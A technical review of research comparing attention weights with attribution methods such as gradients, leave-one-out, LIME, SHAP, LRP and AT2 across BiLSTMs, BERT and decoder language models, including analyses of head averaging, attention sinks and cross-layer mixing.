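The last column of the table comes from an encoder that processes each word separately, so no hidden state contains information about other words. With this encoder, tau rose to between 0.50 and 0.79. This is probably better evidence against the claim that tau is mostly noise than the comparison of gradients with leave-one-out, because the texts contain the same unimportant words and tau is still high. The low scores must be at least partly due to how the BiLSTM mixes information between words.

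The BiLSTM's two attribution scores, gradients and leave-one-out, did not agree closely with each other either. Over the 12 datasets, attention's agreement averaged about 0.31 with gradients and 0.27 with leave-one-out. The agreement between gradients and leave-one-out was only 0.2 to 0.25 higher, so it was probably about 0.5. On SNLI, it was no higher than the agreement between attention and leave-one-out.

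### Training a model so that attention agrees better

Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, blamed hidden states that are too much alike. If all the hidden states point in nearly the same direction, their weighted sum will also point that way, whatever the weights are. They measured this with conicity, the average cosine similarity between each hidden state $h_i$ and the mean $\bar h$ of all the hidden states in the text:

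$$\text{conicity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos(h_i, \bar h)$$

Ordinary LSTMs had a conicity of 0.43 to 0.77, depending on the dataset. Vectors pointing in random directions would have had a much lower conicity, 0.02 on the clinical notes.

Mohankumar and colleagues then trained LSTMs with a penalty on conicity. On SST, conicity fell from 0.68 to 0.20, and the mean Pearson correlation between attention and gradients rose from 0.71 to 0.83. Accuracy fell from 81.8% to 80.0%. The correlation rose more where it had been low, from 0.43 to 0.77 on Amazon reviews, from 0.19 to 0.58 on Quora question pairs and from 0.16 to 0.70 on bAbI-2.

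The penalty did not always bring attention closer to the attribution scores. On SNLI, conicity fell from 0.56 to 0.12, but the correlation with gradients also fell, from 0.58 to 0.51, and with integrated gradients from 0.38 to 0.26. The measures of agreement also sometimes gave conflicting results. On the drug-reaction tweets, Pearson's r with gradients rose from 0.65 to 0.80, but the Jensen-Shannon divergence rose from 0.08 to 0.12, which indicates less agreement.

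Even without the penalty, these correlations are much higher than those of Jain and Wallace. On 20 Newsgroups, Pearson's r was 0.72, while Jain and Wallace's tau was 0.07 to 0.21. The two teams trained different networks (one read the text in one direction, the other in both), but most of the gap probably comes from the difference between r and tau. Both numbers could be right if attention and gradients give the highest scores to the same few words but rank the rest differently, as in the seven-word example. The disagreement is more serious on bAbI-2, where tau was close to zero and Pearson's r was only 0.16 without the penalty.

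### How well attribution methods agree with one another

A tau of 0.2 or 0.3 is hard to judge without knowing what tau two good attribution methods would get when compared with each other. Neely and colleagues compared attribution methods with each other as well as with attention. They used two datasets of single texts (IMDb and SST-2) and three of sentence or question pairs (MNLI, SNLI and Quora). On each dataset, they trained two models, Jain and Wallace's BiLSTM and DistilBERT, which is a smaller and faster version of the transformer BERT. They trained each model three times from different random seeds, then computed the average tau between every pair of methods on 500 test examples per model.

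The five attribution methods were LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. The last two estimate SHAP values, with Grad-SHAP building on integrated gradients and Deep-SHAP on DeepLIFT. The attention scores were the raw attention weights for the BiLSTM and attention rollout from the classification token for DistilBERT.

On DistilBERT and IMDb, rollout had a tau of 0.25 with DeepLIFT and 0.18 with integrated gradients. The attribution methods generally agreed no more closely with each other. LIME had a tau of only 0.11 with integrated gradients and 0.07 with DeepLIFT. Agreement was higher between integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP (0.55) and between DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP (0.48), but the methods in each pair share much of an algorithm, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP are meant to estimate the same quantity, yet their tau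 was 0.11.

Those two related pairs would flatter the attribution methods in a comparison with attention. Averaging the published correlations without them gives:

| Dataset | DistilBERT: rollout with attribution | DistilBERT: attribution methods with one another | BiLSTM: attention with attribution | BiLSTM: attribution methods with one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
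| SST-2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.66 |
| MNLI | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Quora | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| SNLI | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

On DistilBERT, rollout agreed with the attribution methods at least as well as they agreed with one another on all five datasets. On the BiLSTM, attention agreed with the attribution methods clearly less well for single texts than they agreed with one another (average tau 0.66). The gap was smaller for sentence pairs, and on SNLI attention agreed with the attribution methods slightly better than they agreed with one another.

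Neely and colleagues suggest that sentence pairs are harder to explain with a ranking of words. If a word in one sentence contradicts a word in the other, a method could reasonably rank either one higher.

Attention may also agree poorly with attribution on the BiLSTM because that model's accuracy hardly depends on attention. With equal weights on all words, the BiLSTM's accuracy on IMDb was 87.4%, against 87.2% with learned weights, and it lost at most 1 to 2% on any dataset. If the learned weights make so little difference, there is no strong reason for them to track what drives the output. DistilBERT depended more on its attention. Equal weights lowered its accuracy from 78% to 60% on MNLI, where rollout also agreed best with attribution. However, agreement was second best on IMDb, where equal weights lowered DistilBERT's accuracy by only about one point, so the connection between dependence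 on attention and agreement with attribution is loose at best.

The choice of attribution method also matters. On IMDB, Jain and Wallace found a tau of 0.43 to 0.44 between a BiLSTM's attention and its gradients. Neely and colleagues used the same architecture, on reviews of up to 240 tokens, and found only 0.20 to 0.25 with their five methods. One possible reason is that Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when computing gradients, which may favour agreement. A word then affects the output only through the weighted sum, so each hidden state's attention weight directly scales the part of the gradient that passes through that state.

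### Whether a better measure or better training closes the gap

Jukić and colleagues repeated the comparison among attribution methods on four datasets of single texts, using Pearson's r as well as tau. Agreement was higher with r but still low. On DistilBERT and IMDB, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients had a tau of 0.13 and an r of 0.27. Averaged over all pairs of methods, including related ones, tau was 0.18 and r was 0.36. The methods therefore disagreed about which tokens get large scores, as well as about the order of the unimportant ones.

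Rank correlation is not always lower than Pearson correlation. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compares signals such as attribution scores between different open language models. For attribution scores, Spearman's rho was slightly lower than the squared Pearson correlation, even though squaring a correlation makes it smaller. The ranks were unstable because many scores were near zero, which lowered rho. But between perturbation size and unsigned attribution, pooled over all prompts, rho was 0.49 and the squared Pearson correlation was only 0.11, or an r of about 0.33.

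For BiLSTMs, agreement between the same two attribution methods differed widely between two studies. Neely and colleagues found a tau of 0.73 between integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on IMDb and 0.87 on SST-2, while Jukić and colleagues found 0.28 and 0.35 with the same architecture and software library. The teams started from different pretrained word vectors and trained their own models, and Jukić and colleagues used the whole test set instead of a sample. It is unclear which of these differences matters most. This variation makes it risky to compare attention's score from one paper with a reference value from another, so both should come from the same trained model.

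Training can also make attribution methods agree better. Jukić and colleagues tried the conicity penalty of Mohankumar and colleagues and another technique, tying, which penalises the squared distance between each hidden state and the embedding of its own word. They used the strongest penalty that kept the F1 score, a measure of classification quality, within three points of the ordinary model on validation data. The table shows the average Pearson correlation between attribution methods:

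| Model and dataset | Ordinary training | Conicity penalty | Tying |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, SST | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| BiLSTM, IMDB | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| DistilBERT, SST | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| DistilBERT, IMDB | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.51 |

Tying raised agreement in all four cases, while the conicity penalty was less reliable and did not raise it for DistilBERT on SST. None of these correlations involves attention, so the penalty Mohankumar and colleagues used may have improved agreement between attention and gradients partly by making the model easier to explain by any method. Because the penalty also changed the model, their result provides little evidence about whether attention in an ordinarily trained LSTM reflects what that LSTM uses.

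Jukić and colleagues found that attribution methods agreed less on texts that were easy for the model to classify than on harder ones. On SUBJ, a dataset of objective and subjective sentences, the average r was 0.28 for texts that the model classified correctly after every round of training, and 0.48 for texts that it classified correctly after only two or three of the five rounds. They suspect that easy texts contain several pieces of evidence, each enough for the right answer, so small changes to the input barely affect the output.

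This fits the toy model of a review containing both "superb" and "moving", where half the methods give both words a score of zero. If this explanation is right, attribution methods would look worse on a test set full of easy examples than on one full of borderline cases. Any comparison with attention would have the same bias.

### Disagreement outside text classification

Attribution methods also disagree on data other than text. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods, not including attention, on criminal-justice and credit records, news texts and photographs. On the records, the gradient methods fell into two groups that agreed poorly with each other. The plain gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, and gradient times input agreed closely with integrated gradients. This split matches the distinction between sensitivity and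 contribution, so the methods probably disagree at least partly because they measure different things.

Disagreement also tended to grow with the number of features and the complexity of the model. It was stronger for credit records with 20 features than for criminal-justice records with seven, and at least as strong for a neural network as for logistic regression. On news texts, with an LSTM as the model and every word as a feature, LIME had rank correlations of 0.4 to 0.6 with the other methods, while KernelSHAP, a sampling-based version of SHAP, had only 0.2 to 0.4. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models are harder to approximate and that different methods make different errors. This would fit the lower agreement found for DistilBERT than for the BiLSTM.

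The photographs gave the most extreme results. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole patches of each image, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels. Because the methods also differed, the size of the scored regions may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap is a reason to check whether attention and attribution agree better on phrases or sentences than on single tokens.

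Of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 21 had often run into these disagreements. In a follow-up study, participants saw two conflicting explanations and could choose one or neither. They chose KernelSHAP in two thirds of the disagreements that involved it, although there was no agreed way to tell which explanation was right.

### Leave-one-out as the reference on BERT

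Most of these comparisons treat all methods as equals. Leave-one-out has some claim to be the reference, because it depends only on the model's outputs and not on how the network computes them. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, tested how well faster methods reproduce it on the standard 12-layer version of BERT. They masked one token at a time, recorded the change in the logit and correlated these changes with each method's scores. The mean Pearson correlations were:

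| Method | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |

Rollout and integrated gradients, one of the most common attribution methods, were both nearly unrelated to leave-one-out. Only the two variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) correlated clearly with it. The variants differ in how they handle the step where a head multiplies attention weights by value vectors. CP-LRP treats the weights as constants and passes all the relevance back through the values. AttnLRP gives half the relevance to the values and half to the weights, then passes the weights' half back through the softmax to the queries and keys.

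You et al. use a product of three numbers to show why equal splitting can go wrong. Suppose a network computes $x_1x_2x_3$ from the inputs 2, 3 and 4, giving 24. If it multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$ first, equal splitting gives 12 to $x_3$ and 12 to the product $x_1x_2$, which then passes 6 to each of its factors. The scores are 6, 6 and 12. If the network multiplies $x_2$ by $x_3$ first, the scores are 12, 6 and 6. The highest-scoring input changes from $x_3$ to $x_1$, even though the function is the same. Leave-one-out gives all three inputs a score of 24 in both cases, because setting any of them to zero reduces the output to zero.

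The effect also appeared in a small image classifier without a softmax. Two versions of the classifier computed the same function but multiplied their matrices in a different order. The correlation between their AttnLRP scores was 0.79 instead of 1, and their correlation with leave-one-out scores was close to zero.

CP-LRP did much better than AttnLRP on SST, with most of the gain coming from the middle and later layers. This is a little surprising, since CP-LRP treats attention weights as constants even though deleting a word changes them. You et al. attribute the result to errors in AttnLRP's approximation of the softmax, which works for tiny changes, whereas removing a token is a large one. But the two variants were practically tied on IMDB, so treating the weights as constants may not help on longer texts.

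The near-zero results for integrated gradients need some caution because You et al. rescaled all scores to sum to one for each text. If they did this to signed scores, dividing by a negative total would reverse every sign and could turn a positive correlation negative. Averaging over texts might then cancel real agreement. Rollout's own scores are never negative, but reversing the leave-one-out scores would affect its correlation too.

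### Why one attention ranking cannot match every class

Attention is also at a disadvantage when a model chooses between several classes, because its ranking barely changes with the class being explained. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) compares each method's rankings for two different classes. Tau between the two rankings was close to 1 for raw attention and rollout, but below 0.05 for several class-specific methods, including one that multiplies attention by its gradient.

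A single attention ranking can agree only to a limited extent with attribution rankings that differ by class. Suppose the attribution rankings for two classes have a tau of zero with each other, so they order half of all token pairs the same way and half in opposite ways. The attention ranking can match both on the first half, but on each pair in the second half it must contradict one of them. Its agreement rate with the two rankings therefore averages at most 75%, which corresponds to an average tau of 0.5. A tau of 0.4 would be close to the maximum in this situation.

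The limit does not apply to a classifier with a single yes-or-no output if the researcher uses absolute attribution scores, because the ranking is then the same for both answers. Jain and Wallace's film-review models were of this kind, so the limit cannot explain their low scores.

### Language models that generate text

Most current chatbots use decoder-only models, which predict each token from the ones before it. Comparisons on these models need an attribution score that is independent of attention. In *Don't Take Things Out of Context*, for example, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) trace step-by-step reasoning with a saliency score that multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, so the score would agree with attention to some extent by construction.

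Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, made a more independent comparison on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small decoder-only model with 336 heads. Their attention score for token $s$ adds up the attention that it receives from all later positions $t$ and all heads $h$, including its attention to itself:

$$a_s \propto \sum_h \sum_{t \ge s} a^{(h)}_{ts}\, \|W_O^{(h)} v_s^{(h)}\|$$

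Here $v_s^{(h)}$ is the token's value vector, and $W_O^{(h)}$ is the matrix that converts the head's output back into the format of the token vectors. The second factor is therefore the size the converted output would have if the head attended only to that token.

The attribution score comes from the Jacobian, the full table of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its inputs. If $J_{ts}$ is the part that links the embedding of token $s$ to the logits at position $t$, the score is

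$$j_s \propto \sum_{t \ge s} \|J_{ts}\|_F$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. It measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to a small change in the token, whether the effect travels through attention or through any other part of the network.

Early tokens tend to get higher values on both scores because more positions can attend to them, so Maiorca and colleagues removed the average effect of position before computing Spearman's rho. The mean rho over 85 documents was 0.635, or 0.534 without the factor for the size of the head's output. For roughly normally distributed data, these values correspond to a tau of about 0.45 and 0.37, similar to the higher values Jain and Wallace found for the BiLSTM.

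The rho of 0.635 may overstate how well attention explains a particular answer. Both scores sum effects on every prediction in the document, while an explanation usually concerns one. Errors that differ between predictions could cancel in the sum, so agreement on the next token alone might be lower.

Matching the attention scores of one document with the Jacobian scores of another gave a rho of only 0.022. This rules out a leftover effect of position, but both scores might still be higher for certain kinds of words, such as rare ones, in every document. This control would not detect that, because mismatched documents have different words at the same positions.

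Maiorca and colleagues also measured attention in 67 language models and found that each model's scores correlated with the consensus of the others at an average rho of 0.87. They then computed gradient-based scores for Mamba and RWKV-4, two kinds of language model that have no attention mechanism. Those scores agreed with the attention of the 67 models about as well as a transformer's gradient-based scores did. Much of the agreement may therefore come from the text itself, with some tokens mattering to almost any model that predicts what comes next. To show that attention reflects what its own model uses, researchers would need to find that it agrees better with that model's attribution scores than with a different model's scores on the same text.

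## Averaging over attention heads

Maiorca and colleagues added up attention over all 336 heads of Qwen2.5-0.5B before comparing it with gradients. Any comparison on a transformer needs to combine the heads somehow, because each head ranks the tokens differently. Most researchers take a plain average. Averaging often raises agreement with attribution scores, partly for a purely statistical reason, but it works much better on some models than on others.

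### Ways to combine heads

Within a layer, researchers usually take the mean over heads, take the maximum, pick one head, or compute a weighted sum. These choices can lead to different rankings. Suppose a layer has three heads, which give the words "not", "good" and "film" the following weights:

| | not | good | film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Head 2 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
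| Head 3 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Mean | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Maximum | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Weighted sum (half the weight on head 1) | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The mean ranks "good" first, while the maximum and the weighted sum rank "not" first.

Taking the mean gives every head equal weight, even though some heads may matter more to the prediction than others. *InfoMem* (2026), for example, scores passages by the attention they receive from the tokens of a known answer, averaged over the heads of the model's final layer. The model instead concatenates the heads' outputs and multiplies the result by a learned matrix, which can amplify one head and almost cancel another.

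Taking the maximum over heads counts a token as important if any head attends to it strongly. This preserves a signal that only one head carries, such as the weight on "not" above. But it also preserves any strong weight a head puts on an unimportant token, so the more heads a layer has, the more unimportant tokens get high scores.

Picking one head requires knowing which head to trust. *RCStat* (2025) compares the best and worst heads in one layer, as ranked by its own scoring method. The best head focused sharply on the tokens of the correct number, while the worst spread its attention over mostly irrelevant tokens. The explanation can therefore depend heavily on which head is chosen, and a head that looks ideal on one text may be useless on another.

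A weighted sum lets some heads count more than others. One way to choose the weights is to use gradients, as Eggen and colleagues do. Grad-ELLM, the method introduced in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, weights each component of the attention output by the gradient of the next token's logit. It also replaces the softmax weights with query-key products rescaled to run from 0 to 1, because softmax can give one token nearly all the weight. Methods like these need a backward pass for every prediction, and they will agree with gradient-based attribution partly because both use gradients.

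### Why a mean can agree better than its parts

Averaging attention weights over heads can raise their agreement with the attribution scores even if no single head agrees well with those scores. Suppose a researcher standardises each head's weights to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one over the tokens of a text. Let $r$ be the heads' average Pearson correlation with the attribution scores, and $q$ their average correlation with one another.

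The sum of $H$ heads then has a covariance of $Hr$ with the standardised attribution scores. Its variance is $H + H(H-1)q$, because each head contributes 1 and each of the $H(H-1)$ ordered pairs of heads contributes $q$ on average. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviation gives the correlation of the sum, which is also that of the mean:

$$R = \frac{Hr}{\sqrt{H + H(H-1)q}} = \frac{r\sqrt{H}}{\sqrt{1 + (H-1)q}}$$

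Psychologists use the same formula to predict how well a test made up of many questions will correlate with some outcome. As $H$ grows, $R$ approaches a ceiling of $r/\sqrt{q}$. For $r = 0.2$, the formula gives:

| Number of heads | $q = 0.04$ | $q = 0.1$ | $q = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 12 (one layer of BERT) | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| 144 (all of BERT) | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
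| Ceiling | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.28 |

In the first column, the heads have nothing in common except their link to the attribution scores. Two heads that each correlate with those scores at 0.2 therefore correlate with each other at 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. Averaging enough such heads would reproduce the attribution scores perfectly, because everything specific to single heads would cancel out. If $q$ is above 0.04, the heads also share something unrelated to attribution, which averaging can't remove.

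An increase from 0.2 to 0.48 after averaging 12 heads therefore needs no special explanation and is not evidence that the model pools its heads in this way. It would help if papers reported $r$ and $q$ along with the agreement of the mean. Readers could then tell whether a low score comes from heads that are individually uninformative or from heads that share a distracting pattern.

The mean of the heads' attention weights correlates more strongly with the attribution scores than the average head does, but it can correlate much less strongly than the best head. For example, suppose one head out of 12 correlates with the attribution scores at 0.6 and the others at zero. The average correlation across heads, $r$, is then 0.05. If the average correlation between pairs of heads, $q$, is 0.1, the mean correlates with the attribution scores at 0.12.

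The formula is exact for Pearson's r but only a rough approximation for rank measures. For roughly normal data, correlations of 0.20, 0.27 and 0.48 correspond to a Kendall's tau of about 0.13, 0.17 and 0.32. So averaging 12 heads could more than double tau or hardly change it, depending on $q$.

The formula also assumes standardised heads, but researchers nearly always average the raw weights. Each head then counts in proportion to the standard deviation of its weights. In a text of 20 tokens, this is 0.22 for a head that puts all its weight on one token and 0.01 for a head that gives half the tokens 0.04 and the other half 0.06, so the focused head counts about 22 times as much. This helps if the focused heads attend to relevant words, but often they don't.

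### Attention sinks

Many heads in trained transformers put most of their weight on a token with little content, typically the first token of the text, a separator or a punctuation mark. Researchers call such tokens attention sinks. The usual explanation is that softmax forces the weights to sum to one, so a head must assign all of its weight even when no token matches the query well.

Averaging over heads doesn't remove an attention sink, because the heads share it. Suppose every head gives a weight of 0.7 to the first of ten tokens, which has an attribution score of zero. The other nine tokens have attribution scores of 1 through 9, and their average weights are exactly proportional to those scores. Over these nine tokens, Pearson's r and Kendall's tau are both 1. Including the first token lowers tau to 0.6 and r to −0.45.

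Sinks may also explain some rankings that look strange to people, such as attention rollout's high scores for punctuation and stopwords in Kancharla's sentiment classifier.

The simplest remedy is to leave the sink out of the comparison, but it matters whether this happens before or after averaging. Suppose two heads give the following weights:

| | First token | great | film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
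| Head B | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Average, then drop the first token | – | 0.195 | 0.305 |
| Drop the first token, rescale each head to sum to one, then average | – | 0.62 | 0.38 |

The first procedure ranks "film" higher and the second ranks "great" higher. Rescaling first gives the small remainder of head A's attention as much influence as nearly all of head B's. This seems hard to justify if head A is mostly inactive on this text, so averaging first is probably safer. Another remedy is to consider the value vectors as well as the weights.

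Studies that trace an answer to a supplied document avoid part of the problem by scoring only the document's tokens, which excludes any marker at the start of the prompt. Attention sinks inside the document, such as full stops, can still distort the scores.

A weighted sum can also subtract the sink. Suppose head 1 is an equal mix of the attribution pattern and an unrelated sink pattern, and head 2 is the sink pattern alone. After standardisation, head 1 correlates with the attribution scores at 0.71 and head 2 at zero, while their mean correlates at only 0.38. Subtracting 0.71 times head 2 from head 1 leaves only the attribution pattern and raises the correlation to 1. A head that is uncorrelated with the attribution scores can therefore improve the combination if its coefficient is negative.

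### Measuring how well scores predict removals

Plain averaging seems to work only for some models. *ContextCite* (2024) tested it on responses that language models wrote after reading a document, using it to try to score how much each document sentence influenced a given sentence of the response. The method averaged attention over all heads in all layers, then summed the result over the tokens of each document sentence.

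*ContextCite* also introduced an attribution method of the same name, which works much like LIME but removes whole sentences of the document instead of words. The fitting procedure favours models with few nonzero coefficients, because a response usually depends on only a few sentences. As a result, as few as 32 removals can be enough for a document of 98 sentences.

The paper used two measures to compare the methods. Both treat the effect of removing text as the truth about influence. The top-k drop removes the $k$ sentences with the highest scores and measures how far the log-probability of the original response falls:

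$$\text{top-}k\text{ drop} = \log p(Y \mid X) - \log p(Y \mid X \text{ without the top } k)$$

Here $X$ is the input and $Y$ is the response. If the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the drop is $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. A larger drop means the method found more influential sentences. For $k = 1$, no method can produce a larger drop than leave-one-out, which measures this drop for every sentence.

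The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests all the scores instead of only the highest. It removes many random sets of sentences and predicts the effect of each removal by adding up the scores of the sentences that remain. The LDS is Spearman's rho between these predictions and the actual probabilities of the response. For example, suppose sentences A, B and C have scores of 3, 1 and 0:

| Sentences kept | Predicted (sum of scores) | Actual probability of the response |
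|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | 0.6 |
| A | 3 | 0.5 |
| B and C | 1 | 0.2 |
| C | 0 | 0.3 |

The predictions put only the last two cases in the wrong order, and the LDS is 0.8.

*ContextCite* reports results for two models on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. Averaged attention came close to the removal-based method on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. Someone who tested only the Llama model could easily have concluded that averaged attention reliably explains predictions.

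### Learning one coefficient per head

In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) suspected that averaging was the problem, because different heads do different things. In their example, Phi-3.5-mini reads a report of an American football game and answers that a kicker made field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 attended strongly to those three numbers in the report, while other heads attended to seemingly unrelated words. When averaged over all heads, attention was highest on an apparently arbitrary token.

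Their method, AT2, gives each head its own coefficient. For a source $s$, which can be a token or a sentence, the score is

$$\tau(s) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \theta_{\ell h}\, A_{\ell h}(s)$$

where $A_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to all the tokens of $s$, averaged over the tokens of the response. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so it needs 1,024 coefficients. If they are all equal, the method reduces to plain averaging, and this is where training starts. Nothing in the formula prevents a coefficient from becoming negative.

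To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran the model 32 times on each of 2,000 examples. In each run, they hid a random subset of the input tokens, half of them on average, by zeroing all attention to them. They converted the probability $p$ of the original response in each run to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which suits a linear model better. They adjusted the coefficients so that the summed scores of the visible tokens correlated as strongly as possible with these values. Training takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but the coefficients can then be used on any new text without hiding tokens again.

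Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested three models. Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini summarised news articles and answered questions from documents, in four datasets. The third, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, writes out its reasoning before it answers, and for this model they tried to find which parts of the reasoning influenced the final answer. Each dataset contributed 400 test examples. They measured the top-5 drop and the LDS for both single tokens and whole sentences.

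AT2 beat plain averaging and gradient scores on all three models. It performed about as well as the *ContextCite* method did with many removals per response, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where plain averaging again did badly. Coefficients learned from a general dataset worked about as well as coefficients learned from the task itself. Those learned on single tokens also worked for sentences.

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026), a separate evaluation, illustrates how demanding this standard is. On Llama 3 8B, the method from *ContextCite* had an LDS of 0.83 on one question-answering dataset and 0.89 on another, while a competing method, TokenShapley, had 0.16 and 0.43.

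According to the same evaluation, both measures tend to favour methods based on leaving text out. They also tend to favour AT2, because its training target is nearly the same as the LDS. Its advantage over gradients, which get no such training, is therefore weak evidence about how good gradients are as explanations. The comparison with plain averaging is more informative because both methods use the same attention weights. AT2 also did well on new texts, so its coefficients were not merely fitted to the training examples. The attention weights in Phi-3.5-mini evidently contain a good deal of information about what influences the output, and plain averaging loses much of it. A low correlation between averaged attention and attribution is therefore not enough to dismiss a model's attention weights. However, finding out which heads to rely on took 64,000 removals and could not have been done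 from the attention weights alone.

The learned coefficients may explain why averaging fails on Phi-3.5-mini. Its largest coefficients are concentrated in the middle layers, whereas Llama-3.1-8B's are spread more evenly over the network. If only some layers contain useful heads, averaging over all layers dilutes their signal. However, two models are too few to confirm this.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also ran a test that uses neither of the two measures. They gave the models questions along with several passages, most of them irrelevant, and kept only the passages with the highest scores. Selecting passages with AT2 improved the answers more than selecting them with averaged attention or with the method from *ContextCite* using 32 removals. This is useful evidence because AT2's training did not reward correct answers, although the coefficients in this test came from the same question-answering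 dataset.

Once trained, AT2 takes less than half the time of a single run of the model. The method from *ContextCite* needs at least 32 runs per response, so the time AT2 saves makes up for its training time after about 2,000 responses.

AT2 has limits that better coefficients would not fix. It adds up separate scores for each source, so it misses interactions, such as two sentences that matter only together. It also relies on attention weights, which are not specific to one output. As Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out, a model that finds "cat" and "dog" almost equally likely probably attends to tokens relevant to both words, whichever one it then produces.

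### Attention and gradients for single heads

Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, found that the useful heads are often not the ones that attend most strongly to the relevant words. They studied four language models on translations that depend on earlier sentences. To translate "it" into German, for instance, a model has to know the grammatical gender of the noun that "it" refers to.

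For each head and each pair of related words, such as the German pronoun and its noun, they calculated the average attention weight between the two and the gradient of a loss with respect to that weight. The loss is positive when the model gives a wrong word a higher probability than the right one. They then forced the head to put 99% of its attention on the related word and measured the change in accuracy.

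The gradients correlated moderately to strongly with the change in accuracy. In a simpler task, where the model must work out which of two people receives a drink, their correlation with the change in the model's output was 0.67 (Pearson's r) and 0.69 (Spearman's rho). But many heads with high average attention brought no improvement when forced to attend even more.

Maka and colleagues tested whether these heads were already attending as much as they needed to, which would explain the result. They set the attention of selected heads to values between 0.01 and 0.99. Accuracy did not drop significantly even at the lowest values, so the model could do without this attention. The researchers suspect that other heads do the same job.

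The gradient and the forced increase both concern what would happen if a head attended *more*, so it is natural that they agree. An attention weight describes what the head does at present. Lowering the attention is the more relevant test of present use, but Maka and colleagues ran it on only a few heads, so it is too early to conclude that gradients are better than attention weights at identifying what a model uses.

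The choice of loss also greatly affected the gradients. The researchers measured how well each loss ranked the helpful heads, using average precision, which is 1 if all the helpful heads come first. For one model, their loss scored 0.54, while the ordinary log-probability of the correct word, which many attribution methods would use as the output, scored 0.005. Gradients for single examples, which an explanation of one prediction would rely on, were also unreliable and could change sign as the attention varied. They became stable only when added up over the whole dataset.

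Heads can also push a prediction in opposite directions, which an average of attention weights cannot show. If two heads each give a token a weight of 0.5 and push equally hard in opposite directions, the average weight is 0.5 but the net effect is zero. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) found heads with opposite effects in a 12-layer classifier that detects prompt injections, texts designed to manipulate a language model. They scored each head by how far its output pushed the prediction towards "injection" or "benign", multiplied by its share in the model's internal representation. A few heads dominated, mainly in the last two layers, and some pushed towards "injection" and others towards "benign".

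Negative coefficients would solve this if each head always pushed the prediction towards the same class. But Bouger and colleagues found that the same head could push towards either class, depending on the input. For such a head, no fixed coefficient, including one learned by AT2, would be right for every text.

When they removed the six most influential heads, the classifier's F1 score fell by at most 0.015, from about 0.91. They take this as a sign that other heads can compensate. If so, removing heads one at a time would understate their importance, much as leave-one-out understates the importance of redundant words.

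## Combining attention across layers

Averaging over heads still leaves one attention matrix per layer, so BERT has 12 for each text. Although the classifier makes its prediction from the last layer's output, that layer's attention may be a poor explanation because the vector at each position already mixes information from many words. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed two methods, attention rollout and attention flow, for tracing attention back to the input words. In a small model, both agreed with attribution scores much better than last-layer attention did, but in a pretrained transformer they were barely better.

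### What upper-layer weights refer to

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (*On Identifiability in Transformers*, 2019) measured how much BERT mixes information from different words. They ran 408 examples containing 21,723 tokens through the model and first tested whether they could identify the original token at each position from its vector. For each layer, they trained a linear map from its vectors back to the input embeddings, then picked the closest token in the same text. Even in the last layer, this recovered 93% of the tokens.

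They then measured how much each input token contributes to the vector at a position. If $e_j$ is the vector at position $j$ in some layer and $x_i$ is the embedding of input token $i$, the contribution is

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\|\partial e_j / \partial x_i\|}{\sum_k \|\partial e_j / \partial x_k\|}$$

Saliency scores for a vector inside the model, rescaled to sum to one at each position, measure how much each token contributes to that position. A position's own token contributed a median of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, another token contributed more than the position's own in 30% of cases.

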